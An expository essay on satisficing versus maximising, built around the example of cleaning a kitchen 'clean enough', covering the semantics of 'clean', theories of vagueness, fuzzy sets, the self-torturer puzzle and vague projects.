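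Sometimes there is no global optimum to aim for. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day to drink it. No day is best, but waiting forever means never drinking the wine, so the immortal has to pick a day even though the next would be better. More realistically, someone torn between caring for her family and fighting for a cause may find that neither choice is best overall. Schmidtz says that picking something is still better than dithering, but that doesn't rank the two choices.

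A decision theorist could try to produce a ranking with Ramsey's method of gambles, asking Ana how much of her evening she would give up for each extra bit of shine until her answers implied a complete set of preferences. Tenenbaum points out that the answers need not track anything significant. If Ana has never weighed shine against minutes so finely, she may be making up the trade-offs as she answers.

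### The cost of counting the costs

Even where a best stopping point exists, finding it takes time. In Schmidtz's example, a shopper choosing toothpaste could look for the exact point at which trying another brand is no longer worth the trouble, but she might have to gather information that isn't worth having for such a choice. She could settle for being roughly right about when to stop, but Schmidtz says that this is satisficing again. If she insists on the best amount of thought about when to stop, she also has to work out how much thought that question deserves, and so on without end. The same problem arises when Ana hires a cleaner after a series of trials. If her cut-off is already near the best one, calculating the best one exactly would gain her no more than the cost of a single trial, but she can't know this until she has done the calculation.

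Schmidtz worries about a similar regress in his own theory. If people look at their lives as a whole to decide how much time each pursuit deserves, how do they decide how long to spend doing so? He answers that they may not need to decide. People sleep when they are tired without first calculating how much sleep to get. Likewise, they start reflecting when their pursuits conflict, and stop once they have resolved the conflict or something more urgent comes up, such as making dinner. They can also budget time for reflection as they would for anything else.

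This is a plausible account of how reflection ends, but it doesn't show that reflection ends at the best moment. A maximiser can reply that it doesn't need to, because the regress is a problem for the idea that rational people calculate the best stopping point and the best amount of calculation, but not for the idea that habit and experience lead them to stop at about the right time, whether or not they calculate anything.

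That is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence, but someone defending it can make it too easy to confirm. If Ana stops after twelve minutes, they can say that the thirteenth was not worth the boredom, and they could have said the same of the twenty-first if she had stopped after twenty. Unless someone measures the boredom separately, we can assume whatever amount fits her choice. Maximising with the costs counted then fits every choice and so explains none of them, like the function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does.

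The claim becomes testable if researchers fix the costs before they look at the choices. In the prize experiment by Caplin and his colleagues, for example, the best cut-off fell as time ran out, but there was no sign that the students' cut-offs did. Another test is to remove the cost. Suppose Ana gets a free, silent machine that cleans the kitchen overnight, with one button for "clean enough" and another for "spotless". If she used to stop only to save effort, she will now press "spotless". If she doesn't mind which button she presses, effort was not the whole explanation. Someone defending the claim can still say that Ana places no value on further cleanliness, but that explanation does not depend on costs.

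### A function with two values

That explanation can be made exact when the cut-off is fixed and Ana sees all her options at once. Suppose four cleaners have each cleaned an identical kitchen for the same price, with results that score 4, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10. Ana accepts anything that scores at least 6. Let x be the score of a kitchen and define

u(x) = 1 if x ≥ 6, and 0 otherwise.

The kitchens that score 6, 7 and 9 have the highest value of u, and they are exactly the ones Ana accepts. The same is true of any set with at least one acceptable kitchen, because u is 1 for every kitchen that reaches the cut-off and 0 for the rest. If no kitchen reaches the cut-off, u gives a 2 and a 5 the same value. Ana would probably prefer the 5, and representing that preference would take a function with more than two values.

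Unlike the function that gives 1 to whatever Ana does, this one can be used to predict her choices. It implies that she will reject a 5 whenever a 6 is available, including in kitchens she has not seen yet. But it also implies that she is indifferent between a 6 and a 9. The house seller who is content with $150,000, but would take $160,000 if offered both, is therefore not maximising a function of this kind.

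The match also depends on Ana knowing the results. If she doesn't, the expected value of u is the probability that a kitchen will reach the cut-off. A maximiser of u would have to choose a cleaner who succeeds on 95% of visits over one who succeeds on 90%, but Ana might think 90% is good enough.

Another difficulty arises if the cut-off depends on which options are available. Ana, for example, might have no fixed standard and accept any kitchen at least as clean as the average of those available.

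| Scores on offer | Average | Scores she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 2, 5, 7 | about 4.7 | 5 and 7 |

If Ana were maximising some function u of the scores, the first row would require u(7) to be greater than u(5), because she rejects the 5, and the second would require them to be equal, because she accepts both. No function can satisfy both requirements. The rows differ only by a kitchen that she rejects.

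Ana's rule breaks a standard consistency condition, which requires that an option someone would accept from a larger set stays acceptable when other options are removed. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) derives a theory of satisficing by weakening this condition. He proves that weakening it is equivalent to dropping the assumption that people fully perceive their own preferences among the available options. So someone who breaks the condition may still have a ranking that she perceives only imperfectly. A function could then represent her preferences even though her choices do not maximise it.

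A maximiser might keep the function by counting "a 5 when there is a 2 on offer" and "a 5 when there isn't" as different outcomes. But unless there is an independent reason to think Ana cares about the difference, this makes the function fit whatever she does. A better reply is that the extra kitchen gives her information, perhaps about how hard these kitchens are to clean. This reply works well when options arrive one at a time, since a seller who receives several low offers has learned something about the next one. It works less well when Ana already has all the finished kitchens in front of her and knows their scores.

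All these functions assume that a kitchen either reaches the cut-off or doesn't. If the cut-off is sharp, a maximiser can usually explain why Ana stops, either by the costs of cleaning further or by her indifference to further cleanliness. But if she only wants the kitchen "clean enough", neither 1 nor 0 may be the right value for some worktops. Giving those worktops 0.5 would not help much, because she would then need exact points where 0.5 begins and ends. Counting the costs does not remove the difficulty either, because Ana also wants enough of a free evening, and that "enough" is no more definite. Tenenbaum argues that, for indeterminate goals pursued through many actions, satisficing would be the right rule even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation.

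## What makes "clean" and "enough" vague

"Clean enough" combines an adjective with a word that refers to a purpose, and the two words are vague for different reasons. If "clean" meant free of dirt, the standard would be precise, but Ana would never meet it.

### "Clean"

Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, call "clean" a total adjective, because it describes the absence of something, and "dirty" a partial one, because it describes the presence of something. A clean knife has no dirt on it, but a dirty knife may still be partly clean. A worktop can be almost clean, but "almost dirty" usually sounds odd. In an example they take from the linguist Yoon, the toys in a nursery are dirty if some of them are, but clean only if all of them are. Kitchens are probably similar. One greasy hob can make a kitchen dirty, whereas a clean kitchen needs a clean hob, floor and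 worktop, much as Simon's searcher rejects an option that falls short on any attribute.

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally put "clean" in the same class as "full", "flat" and "closed". In their view, these adjectives strictly apply only to things that have the property to the maximum degree, whereas a minimal amount of dirt makes something dirty. *Granularity shifting* likewise counts a shirt with one stain as dirty. "Tall" and "expensive" depend instead on a comparison. For example, the Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap compared with other space missions but expensive compared with other things that have "Pathfinder" in their name.

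Kennedy and McNally support the strict reading with a joke. Someone offers a friend another beer because his glass is empty, and the friend objects that it still has a few drops in it. The joke works only because, strictly speaking, he is right. Ana's mother could similarly object that the worktop isn't clean because it has a crumb on it by the toaster. This kind of objection doesn't work for "tall", because a man can be tall even if he could be taller.

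People still call worktops clean when there are a few crumbs on them. Kennedy and McNally suggest that this is loose talk, and they borrow an account of it from Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*. If Mary arrives fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. On Lasersohn's account, the strict meaning of an expression has a "halo" of alternatives that differ from it only in ways people can ignore in the context. Whether people can ignore a deviation depends on the context as well as its size. Raiders waiting for a town to fall asleep can ignore a few insomniacs who are awake at home, but not the same number of lookouts. Ana can ignore a breadcrumb when she is about to chop onions, but not a speck of raw chicken of the same size.

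Kennedy and McNally also mention the possibility that people measure more or less finely. A worktop could then count as free of dirt if it has none at the level of detail people are using. When Ana bends down to see the worktop against the light, she switches to a finer level.

Rotstein and Winter doubt that "clean" refers to a single point at the end of a scale. We can say that two towels are both clean but the red one is cleaner, which would be impossible if a clean towel were already as clean as a towel can be. They propose that the context determines what counts as zero dirt, and that anything with no more dirt than that is clean. In *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, Alexandropoulou and Gotzner found that participants distinguished "clean" from "pristine", which fits this proposal. This finding doesn't rule out the strict reading, though, because participants may have understood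 "clean" loosely.

The loose-talk account also has trouble with "dirty". If Ana's mother says "the worktop is dirty", she is telling Ana that it has enough dirt to matter. On the strict reading she would be telling Ana nothing, because every worktop has some dirt on it and the sentence is always true. Dinges (2023), in *Absolute gradable adjectives and loose talk*, points out that halos can't explain this. The strict meaning is always part of the halo, so a halo can make a sentence easier to satisfy but never harder. Dinges repairs the account by adapting the philosopher Daniel Hoek's theory that what a speaker conveys depends on the question people are trying to answer. In the kitchen, the question may be whether someone needs to wipe the worktop again.

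Lasersohn distinguishes loose talk from vagueness, and he would probably classify "clean" as vague. He observes that "very round" sounds fine but "very spherical" doesn't. If an adjective goes with "very", as "clean" does, context sets its cut-off on a scale, so people can truthfully apply it to things that fall short of perfection.

This dispute matters less to Ana than one might expect, because both sides face a question with no sharp answer. One side has to say how much dirt people can ignore, and the other has to say what counts as zero dirt. The strict meaning matters more to someone who tells a machine to make a worktop clean and expects it to follow the instruction literally, because no real worktop would pass.

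Some things may also be neither clean nor dirty. Rotstein and Winter describe a glass with some small spots, which is certainly not clean but not really dirty either, and which the speaker would drink from if someone insisted. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner's participants, by contrast, took "not clean" to mean dirty. The two are compatible if, as Rotstein and Winter suggest, people assume by default that everything is either clean or dirty but drop the assumption when the context calls for it.

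### "Enough"

The word "enough" replaces the adjective's own standard with the standard of a purpose. On the simplest analysis, a surface x is clean enough for a purpose p if

cleanliness of x ≥ the least cleanliness that p requires.

Rotstein and Winter credit the linguist Alan Cruse with observing that a knife clean enough for kitchen use might not be clean enough for surgery. Everyone in the kitchen might call that knife clean, so "clean" does not imply "clean enough". Nor does "clean enough" imply "clean", since a garage floor can be clean enough to park on without being clean.

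The right-hand side of the inequality can be sharp. Suppose a café manager only wants her worktops to pass an inspection, and the inspector passes any surface that reads below 30 on a swab test. "Clean enough to pass" then has a sharp cut-off, even though "clean" does not.

Most domestic purposes are less helpful. If Ana wants a kitchen "fit to cook in", she has replaced one vague phrase with another. Even a purpose she can describe in numbers may not set a minimum level of cleanliness. Suppose each wipe slightly reduces the chance that someone gets food poisoning. No single wipe makes the worktop safe, so Ana still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and she may have only a vague idea of that.

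### Vagueness and four things like it

Two people may disagree about whether a worktop is clean enough for reasons other than vagueness. The cases below differ in what would settle the disagreement.

| | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on context | A worktop is clean enough for a toolbox but not for pastry. | Saying what the worktop is for |
| Dependence on who judges | Ana passes a worktop that her mother fails. | Saying whose standard applies |
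| Ambiguity | "The kitchen is clean" may mean that it is free of dirt or that everything is tidied away. | Saying which meaning the speaker intends |
| Ignorance of a sharp fact | Nobody knows whether a café worktop will read below 30. | Taking a swab |
| Vagueness | Ana knows the purpose, the standard, the meaning and the number of crumbs, and still can't say whether the worktop is clean enough. | None of the above |

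A word is vague if it has borderline cases, such as the worktop in the last row. Vagueness is easy to confuse with context-dependence because many words have both. But settling the context may not remove the borderline cases. Even after people agree to compare the Pathfinder mission only with other space missions, some missions may still be neither expensive nor inexpensive. Kennedy and McNally call this the "grey area".

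Ana and her mother might agree about which of two kitchens is cleaner but have different cut-offs for "clean enough". They might also disagree about which kitchen is cleaner. *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales* reports an experiment on whether such comparisons are matters of opinion. People normally treat "taller" as a matter of fact and "tastier" as a matter of taste. The experiment showed that subjective comparisons are more common than linguists had recognised, and that adjectives fall into objective, subjective and mixed groups.

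One explanation is that many adjectives combine several dimensions. According to Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, Kennedy attributes disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong to differences in how people weight the dimensions. If Ana cares more about grease and her mother more about water marks, they can agree on every stain in two kitchens and still disagree about which kitchen is cleaner. Further inspection will not settle the disagreement, although they may be able to agree on a standard in some other way.

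### One more crumb

The best-known argument about vagueness is the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Suppose Ana wants to roll out pastry on a worktop where crumbs of equal size are spread evenly.

1. A worktop with no crumbs is clean enough.
2. For any number n, if a worktop with n crumbs is clean enough, so is one with n + 1.
3. Therefore, a worktop with 10,000 crumbs is clean enough.

The first premise is true and the conclusion is false. The reasoning seems valid, since it only applies the second premise repeatedly, first to 0, then to 1, then to 2. So the second premise seems to be false. But it is hard to reject, because if it is false, some number of crumbs is clean enough while one more would be too many, and no single crumb seems able to make that difference.

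Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, calls premises like the second one tolerance principles. He reports that philosophers widely agree that such principles are false when they cover every number, however compelling they seem, but they disagree about why. Ana can call a worktop with 40 crumbs borderline, but that does not settle whether she should wipe it. Elson calls this a practical sorites because she has to either wipe the worktop or leave it, and she may face the same choice again after every wipe.

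A vague goal can still be binary, meaning that it is either met or not met. Elson's example is wanting a restful night's sleep, which has no exact minimum but a sleeper either gets or doesn't. He contrasts such desires with comparative ones. Someone who wants as few crumbs as possible has a reason to go from five to four. If Ana only wants a worktop clean enough for pastry, she has no such reason, because five crumbs are already clearly few enough.

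### Is there a line?

Suppose 20 crumbs are clearly few enough for Ana and 60 are clearly too many. The main theories of vagueness differ about the numbers in between, and they have different consequences for her goal.

On the epistemic view, there is a sharp line somewhere between 20 and 60, but people don't know where it is and perhaps can't know. A function that gives 1 to every acceptable worktop and 0 to the rest therefore exists, although nobody can write it down. This is the unwritable-function claim in its purest form. It also lets Ana treat vagueness as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose she thinks that the largest acceptable number of crumbs is equally likely to be any number from 20 to 59. A worktop with n crumbs in this range then has a probability of

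(60 − n)/40

of being clean enough, which is 50% for 40 crumbs. Each crumb she removes adds 2.5 percentage points. If a clean enough worktop is worth 1 to her and removing a crumb costs 0.01, she maximises expected utility by wiping until there are 20 crumbs left and then stopping.

Many people find it incredible that the line exists when nobody drew it. Indeterminists hold that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, and that our usage has not fixed a line. Supervaluationists, who hold a common version of this view, consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. In the example, these are the forty cut-offs from 20 to 59. "This worktop is clean enough" is true if it is true for all forty, false if it is false for all forty, and otherwise indeterminate. A worktop with 40 crumbs passes for only half the cut-offs, so it is indeterminate whether it is clean enough.

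If the indeterminists are right, Ana's goal corresponds to forty functions, and nothing singles out one of them. She could weight them equally, which would produce the same numbers as the formula above, but the equal weights would be her own addition, because usage supplies neither the weights nor a line. This doesn't quite establish the no-function claim. A supervaluationist can say that some function represents the goal, because that is true wherever the line is drawn, even though no function is definitely the right one.

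The remaining theory is that truth comes in degrees. A worktop with 20 crumbs is clean enough to degree 1, one with 60 to degree 0, and one with 40 perhaps to degree 0.5. This explains why the second premise of the sorites is so tempting to accept. Suppose each extra crumb between 20 and 60 lowers the degree by 0.025. On a common rule, an "if … then" statement's degree of truth is 1 minus the drop in degree from its first half to its second, so "If 40 crumbs are few enough, so are 41" is true to degree 0.975. Every step in the argument is almost completely true, but over forty steps the small drops add up, and Ana gets from a completely true claim to a completely false one.

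The theory also has problems. It implies an exact point at which the degree first drops below 1, here the 21st crumb, and that is about as hard to believe in as a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable. Under the usual rules, "the worktop is clean enough and it isn't" is also half true at 40 crumbs, though it sounds like a contradiction.

The worktop's 0.5 can therefore be Ana's confidence that it is on the right side of a hidden line, the share of possible lines under which it is clean enough, or the degree to which it is clean enough. There is a fact for her to be wrong about only in the first case.

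Linguists disagree about whether one such theory could cover every case. Sauerland and Stateva (2007) contrast a monistic view, on which a single mechanism underlies all vagueness in language, with a dualistic view, on which there are two. The dualistic view seems more promising for Ana's phrase, because her mother can rule out loose talk about "clean" by asking for a *perfectly* clean worktop, but no similar word would remove the borderline cases of "clean enough".

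These theories also bear on how people specify goals for AI systems. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that different approaches to AI safety rely, often without reflection, on different views of vagueness. They link preference learning, in which a system infers a reward function from people's behaviour, to the epistemic view that there is a definite answer to find. They link statistical tools for reducing bias to the view that a community's agreement fixes a word's meaning. They link rejecting some systems outright to the view that nothing in the world favours one definition over another. They conclude that mathematics alone can't resolve vagueness, and that developers and the people their systems affect have to deliberate about it.

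That conclusion is plausible, but the links it relies on are weak. A system can estimate how often Ana stops at 40 crumbs without anyone assuming that a hidden line exists. If there is a line that nobody can locate, watching Ana will not reveal it. Dobbe and colleagues illustrate the community view with Persians and Romans who confidently use different cut-offs for "heap". This shows that the cut-off depends on who is judging, but each community's cut-off could still be perfectly sharp.

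### Writing the goal as a fuzzy set

If truth comes in degrees, Ana might be able to write her goal down after all. In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, which can contain things to any degree from 0 to 1. Five years later, in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, Zadeh and the mathematician Richard Bellman used them to represent goals and constraints that people can state only roughly. They treated goals and constraints alike, as Simon had done for organisations, and looked for the option that satisfies all of them to the highest degree.

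Suppose Ana wants the kitchen clean but doesn't want to spend too long on it. She gives each of four possible cleaning times two scores, one for how clean the kitchen would be and one for how acceptable the time is. She then uses the lower score, because a high score on one shouldn't make up for a low score on the other.

| Minutes of cleaning | "Clean" | "Not too long" | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
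| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The highest number in the last column is 0.7, so she should clean for 20 minutes. As a formula, she picks the time t that maximises

min(clean(t), not too long(t)).

This is a utility function over cleaning times. Fuzzy sets let Ana put vague words into it, but she is still a maximiser.

The result also depends on scores that are hard to defend. Suppose Ana lowers the "clean" score for 20 minutes from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises the "not too long" score for 30 minutes from 0.5 to 0.65. The lower of the two scores is now 0.6 for 20 minutes and 0.65 for 30, so she should clean for 30. Either change alone would have left 20 minutes in first place, but it is unclear what reason she would have to prefer the old pair of numbers to the new one. A score of 0.7 for "clean" doesn't correspond to any comparable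 choice, whereas her utility for a spotless kitchen at least corresponded to a gamble that she would accept in exchange for it.

The method depends only on the order of the scores, so if Ana squares every number in the first table, 20 minutes is still the best choice. But she has to be able to order scores across the two columns. Suppose she squares only the "clean" scores, which is how Zadeh proposed to turn "clean" into "very clean". The times keep their order on cleanliness, but the lower of the two scores is now 0.49 for 20 minutes and 0.5 for 30, so she should clean for 30. She therefore has to know whether the kitchen is more clearly "clean" after 20 minutes than 30 minutes is "not too long". Someone who can't weigh a greasy hob against a sticky floor may not be able to make that comparison either.

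Defenders of fuzzy methods reply that nobody meant the scores to be exact. Ana can check how much error her answer tolerates. In the first table, every score could be wrong by up to 0.1 and 30 minutes would still not rank above 20. Reversing the order took a change of 0.15 in one score and 0.1 in another. This is a good answer to the complaint that small errors could ruin the method, but it assumes that there are correct scores for hers to be close to.

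Engineers defend the scores on more practical grounds. They use fuzzy rules to control devices such as washing machines, and adjust the scores until the device works well, as they would tune any other model. If a cleaning robot with these scores keeps leaving the kitchen in a state that Ana likes, she may not need any further justification for the 0.7. But she must still be able to tell when the kitchen is clean enough, so the scores record her judgement and cannot replace it.

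A researcher could also get the scores from a survey. If 70 out of 100 people call the kitchen clean after 20 minutes, the score is 0.7, and others can check it. But this score measures how much people differ, and Ana's own view of the kitchen may be quite definite. Taking the lower score also becomes harder to justify, because if 70 people call the kitchen clean and 80 say that 20 minutes is not too long, anywhere from 50 to 70 people could agree with both.

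Finally, Ana could keep the scores and stop maximising them. Suppose she accepts any cleaning time with a combined score of at least 0.5. Then 20 and 30 minutes both pass under either set of scores, so she no longer has to decide which set is right. The same is true of any cut-off above 0.3 and up to 0.5. But with a cut-off of 0.55, only 20 minutes passes under the original scores, while 30 also passes under the revised ones.

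## Vague goals reached by many small steps

Ana's kitchen is filthy, and a friend is coming to cook tomorrow. Ana has the evening free and a good novel to read. She would much rather spend part of the evening cleaning than let her friend find the kitchen as it is. But at any given minute she would rather read, and one more minute of wiping never turns a kitchen that isn't clean enough into one that is. So she has no reason to wipe at any point, and by midnight she has finished the novel without touching the kitchen.

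Her reasoning has three premises:

1. Ana prefers an evening with enough cleaning to an evening with none.
2. At each minute she prefers reading to wiping, unless wiping for that minute would make the difference between a kitchen that is clean enough and one that isn't.
3. No single minute makes that difference.

If she acts on the second and third premises all evening, she gets a result that, according to the first, she doesn't want. Some philosophers conclude that rational people with goals like this can't be maximisers. Others think the third premise, a sorites premise about minutes instead of crumbs, is false.

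### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1990, and White (2015) quotes his description in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one, but he can never turn it down. Each turn earns him $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to switch the device off.

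Quinn's self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them, and they are irrational by the standard theory. Yet they seem quite ordinary. White notices the same pattern when he walks past a doughnut shop. One more doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance, however many he has already eaten.

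Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), use the case to challenge standard theory. They set out three claims:

1. If someone offered the self-torturer any one turn of the dial on its own, he would take the money.
2. At some setting, he would give back everything he had earned, and pay extra, to return to 0.
3. Neither of these preferences is irrational, and it isn't irrational to have both.

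Standard theory can't accept all three. We can stipulate that someone behaves as the first two describe, so defenders of the theory have to reject the third. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think it is enough to call the preferences circular, because that doesn't explain what is wrong with them. They don't think it is enough to tolerate circular preferences either, because a man who always acts on his preference between neighbouring settings ends up at 1,000, which he would never choose if he could pick any setting on the dial.

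They argue that a good solution should respect a principle they call Non-Segmentation: if the self-torturer faces the whole series of choices, he must stop before the last setting, but if he faces any one of those choices in isolation, he must, or at least may, turn the dial. They support the second half with the case of Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as one of the later settings would. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. Accepting seems perfectly reasonable.

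Suppose Ana is cleaning her kitchen and a neighbour knocks once to ask her outside for a minute to look at the moon. She should go, whatever state the kitchen is in. But if he knocks every minute until midnight, she has to refuse sometimes. A maximiser can't easily treat an offer made once differently from the same offer made as part of a series. If the self-torturer is a maximiser, setting 501 with its extra $10,000 is either better than setting 500 or it isn't, however he got to 500 and whatever offers come later. So if he should refuse the move to 501 as part of the series, he should also refuse it on its own.

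### Enough overall

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that standard theory has no room for vague projects. A vague project is a goal that someone reaches through many actions, with no definite point at which she has completed or lost it. Their main example is writing a book, but Ana's evening has all the features they list:

- She has to wipe for many separate minutes.
- She could have skipped any one of those minutes and still had a clean enough kitchen.
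- At many of them she would prefer to do something else, because that minute is so unlikely to matter.
- If she did something else every time she preferred to, the kitchen would not end up clean enough.
- At every minute, she would rather wipe than never have a clean enough kitchen.

A vague goal is a vague project only if no single action can achieve it. Ana's goal would not be one if she had the overnight cleaning machine, because she could achieve it by pressing a button. It also matters that Ana never reaches a minute at which she has to wipe or fail. Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home, by contrast, can walk past the first six of the seven shops that sell it but then has to stop at the seventh.

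Tenenbaum and Raffman propose that, over the evening, Ana must wipe enough to end up with an acceptable kitchen, without sacrificing too much of whatever else she cares about. At any particular minute, she may read, or she may wipe even though she would prefer to read. If she reads until midnight, she has been irrational, although none of her individual choices was irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". They think it follows from the ordinary principle that rational people take the means to their ends, applied to long stretches of time as well as to single moments.

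The self-torturer has two vague projects: to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. Because of the first he may refuse an offer, and because of the second he must not refuse them all. He is rational if he ends up with an acceptable amount of both. If he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, he has done nothing wrong. Barry's offer, however, won't be repeated. He can accept it without starting a series of offers that he would later need to stop accepting, so he isn't permitted to refuse the money. The theory therefore gives the two answers that Non-Segmentation requires.

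Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that there is nothing more for Ana to know about when to put her book down. People who browse the web before finishing an important memo usually stop in time without any method for choosing the moment. Some psychological mechanism makes them stop when they do, but it doesn't make that moment better than the ones just before and after it.

### Plans and reasons

White thinks that the permissions need limits. Suppose a nearby power plant is leaking radiation, and staying at your desk to write will probably take years off your life. You clearly ought to leave if you could write at home without harming your article, even though writing at your desk is part of a vague project. To explain this, White suggests a modest principle that you should choose an option that would substantially help one of your projects over one that would make no appreciable difference to any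 of them. But this principle also seems to imply that the self-torturer should accept the money every week. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that permissions sometimes lapse, as when someone has to save a loved one from a fire. White objects that they don't explain why the self-torturer's permission doesn't lapse.

Other philosophers, including Michael Bratman and Chrisoula Andreou, argue that the self-torturer should plan in advance which setting to stop at and stick to that plan. White objects that a self-torturer who drifted to 1,000 without ever making a plan has gone badly wrong, even though he had no plan to abandon. White's own rule is that the self-torturer may take a step only if it would have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one.

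White uses a method from Erik Carlson to work out which plans are reasonable. If the self-torturer can't find a definite answer by comparing neighbouring settings, he should compare settings that are further apart, such as 0, 50 and 100, using the smallest gaps that give him one. He should then plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to all the earlier ones. Similarly, Ana may not know whether 31 minutes of cleaning would be better than 30. But if she is sure that 30 would be better than 0, 10 or 20, and that 40 would be worse than 30, she can plan to clean for 30 minutes.

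This advice is useful, and it also narrows the dispute about utility functions. Ana's preferences between 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes may not run in a circle, and if they don't, a utility function can represent them. Any circle would appear only when she compares much finer steps. White still sides with Tenenbaum and Raffman against standard theory, because he accepts that each turn of the dial would be worth taking on its own.

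Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, tries to keep even more of Quinn's assumptions. He grants that advancing always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping. But he argues that at some settings the man could advance only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, and that nobody ought to do what they can do only in that way. He compares this to a belief that is true and good for you, but that you could form only by mistaking a correlation for a cause. The comparison makes the principle plausible, but it is less clear how the principle helps Ana, who would still need to know at which minutes reading stops being an appropriate response to her reasons.

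### The singer who wants to run a marathon

In his later paper on satisficing, Tenenbaum uses vague projects to escape the dilemma he posed for satisficers, that permission to take less than the best is either implausible or really a form of maximising. His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. She can't do both at once, and at any moment she would rather sing. One more second of singing won't ruin her training, but if she sings at every moment she will never be fit to run. So she must be free, at least sometimes, to train when she would rather sing. But she can't use that freedom all the time, or she would never sing.

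If Mary pursues both goals without limit, they conflict, because singing has no natural end point, so she has to revise at least one of them. A maximiser might say that the revised goals must fix which moments go to singing and which to training, and that this amounts to a complete ranking of her options. Tenenbaum replies that she does not need a complete ranking. She can aim for enough singing, given that she is also training, and enough training, given that she also sings. These goals are compatible, and neither sets an exact boundary.

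Tenenbaum argues that Mary can't maximise even one of them, by singing as much as possible while training enough. However much she has sung, singing for another millisecond would still leave her enough time to train, but if she keeps adding milliseconds, she will eventually have too little time left. There is no largest amount of singing to aim for, so trying to reach it is self-defeating. The only standard left is whether she has sung enough and trained enough. This is "proper" satisficing, because Mary is not satisficing in each activity in order to maximise something else. Even a perfect calculator with full information and the same goals would have to satisfice.

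If this is right, Ana can't follow the instruction "read as much as you can while still cleaning enough", but there are many ways for her to read enough and clean enough.

However, Tenenbaum hedges at the crucial step. He says that another millisecond would never make a difference, "or, at the very least", that the person could never know that it would. If there is a last safe moment but Mary doesn't know when it is, a best schedule still exists, and she is uncertain about what it is. Maximisers of expected utility routinely deal with such uncertainty. Maximising is impossible only if there is no last safe moment.

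### The shepherd's cairn

Elson, who defends standard theory, thinks there is such a moment, even if its timing is vague. He takes an example from the political theorist Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to guide him in the hills. Adding one stone never turns a pile into a heap, so he always seems free to put off starting, and he never builds it.

Elson first removes the vagueness. His shepherd, John, needs exactly 15 stones and has ten hours until nightfall. Each stone takes 30 minutes to move and lowers his utility by 4 units, because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. A finished cairn raises it by 200. Once John starts, he has to carry on until dark.

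| Hours of television before starting | Stones by nightfall | Cairn? | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Yes | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| 1 | 18 | Yes | 200 − 72 = 128 |
| 2 | 16 | Yes | 200 − 64 = 136 |
| 2.5 | 15 | Yes | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| 3 | 14 | No | 0 − 56 = −56 |
| 10 | 0 | No | 0 |

John should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. (Elson ignores whether he should allow a margin for accidents.) Each half-hour of waiting up to that point gains him 4 units, but the next loses him 196. If he misses his chance, he should give up on the cairn and watch television all day. A maximiser would do the same. The claim "It is always better to wait another half-hour" is false, because at one point waiting loses him the cairn.

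Now suppose that nobody has said how many stones make a cairn. Twenty are clearly enough and five are clearly too few. The shepherd's argument for waiting forever needs a premise that Elson calls Cairn-Tolerance: if n stones form a cairn, then so do n − 1. If that were true for every n, five stones would form a cairn, since twenty do. The premise is therefore false for some n, whether that number is unknown, as on the epistemic view, or indeterminate. Either way, the shepherd does not always do better by waiting, so maximising does not prevent him from building his cairn.

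The same reply applies to Ana's third premise. At some point, one more minute of cleaning turns a kitchen that isn't clean enough into one that is. Elson admits that his argument depends on theories of vagueness that reject tolerance principles, but he considers those theories overwhelmingly plausible. A theory on which truth comes in degrees might also help Ana. If the kitchen's value depends on the degree to which it is clean enough, each minute in the borderline range is worth a little.

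### Whether every turn is worth taking

Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipated the objection that the self-torturer's puzzle is only a sorites paradox. They replied that, besides looking for the point at which bearable pain becomes unbearable, he has to decide at each setting whether slightly more pain is worth $10,000.

Elson answers that this would not rescue their general claim about vague projects, since someone writing a book or cleaning a kitchen does seem to be looking for the boundary of a vague word. He also argues that the self-torturer's comparisons produce their own sorites. In his model, each turn of the dial adds 5 units of utility from the money and increases the harm from the pain by about a third. Net utility peaks at about 32.5 at setting 10, and by setting 16 the self-torturer is worse off than when he started. If his preferences are vague, the position of the peak is vague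 too, but it is still false that the next turn is always worth taking.

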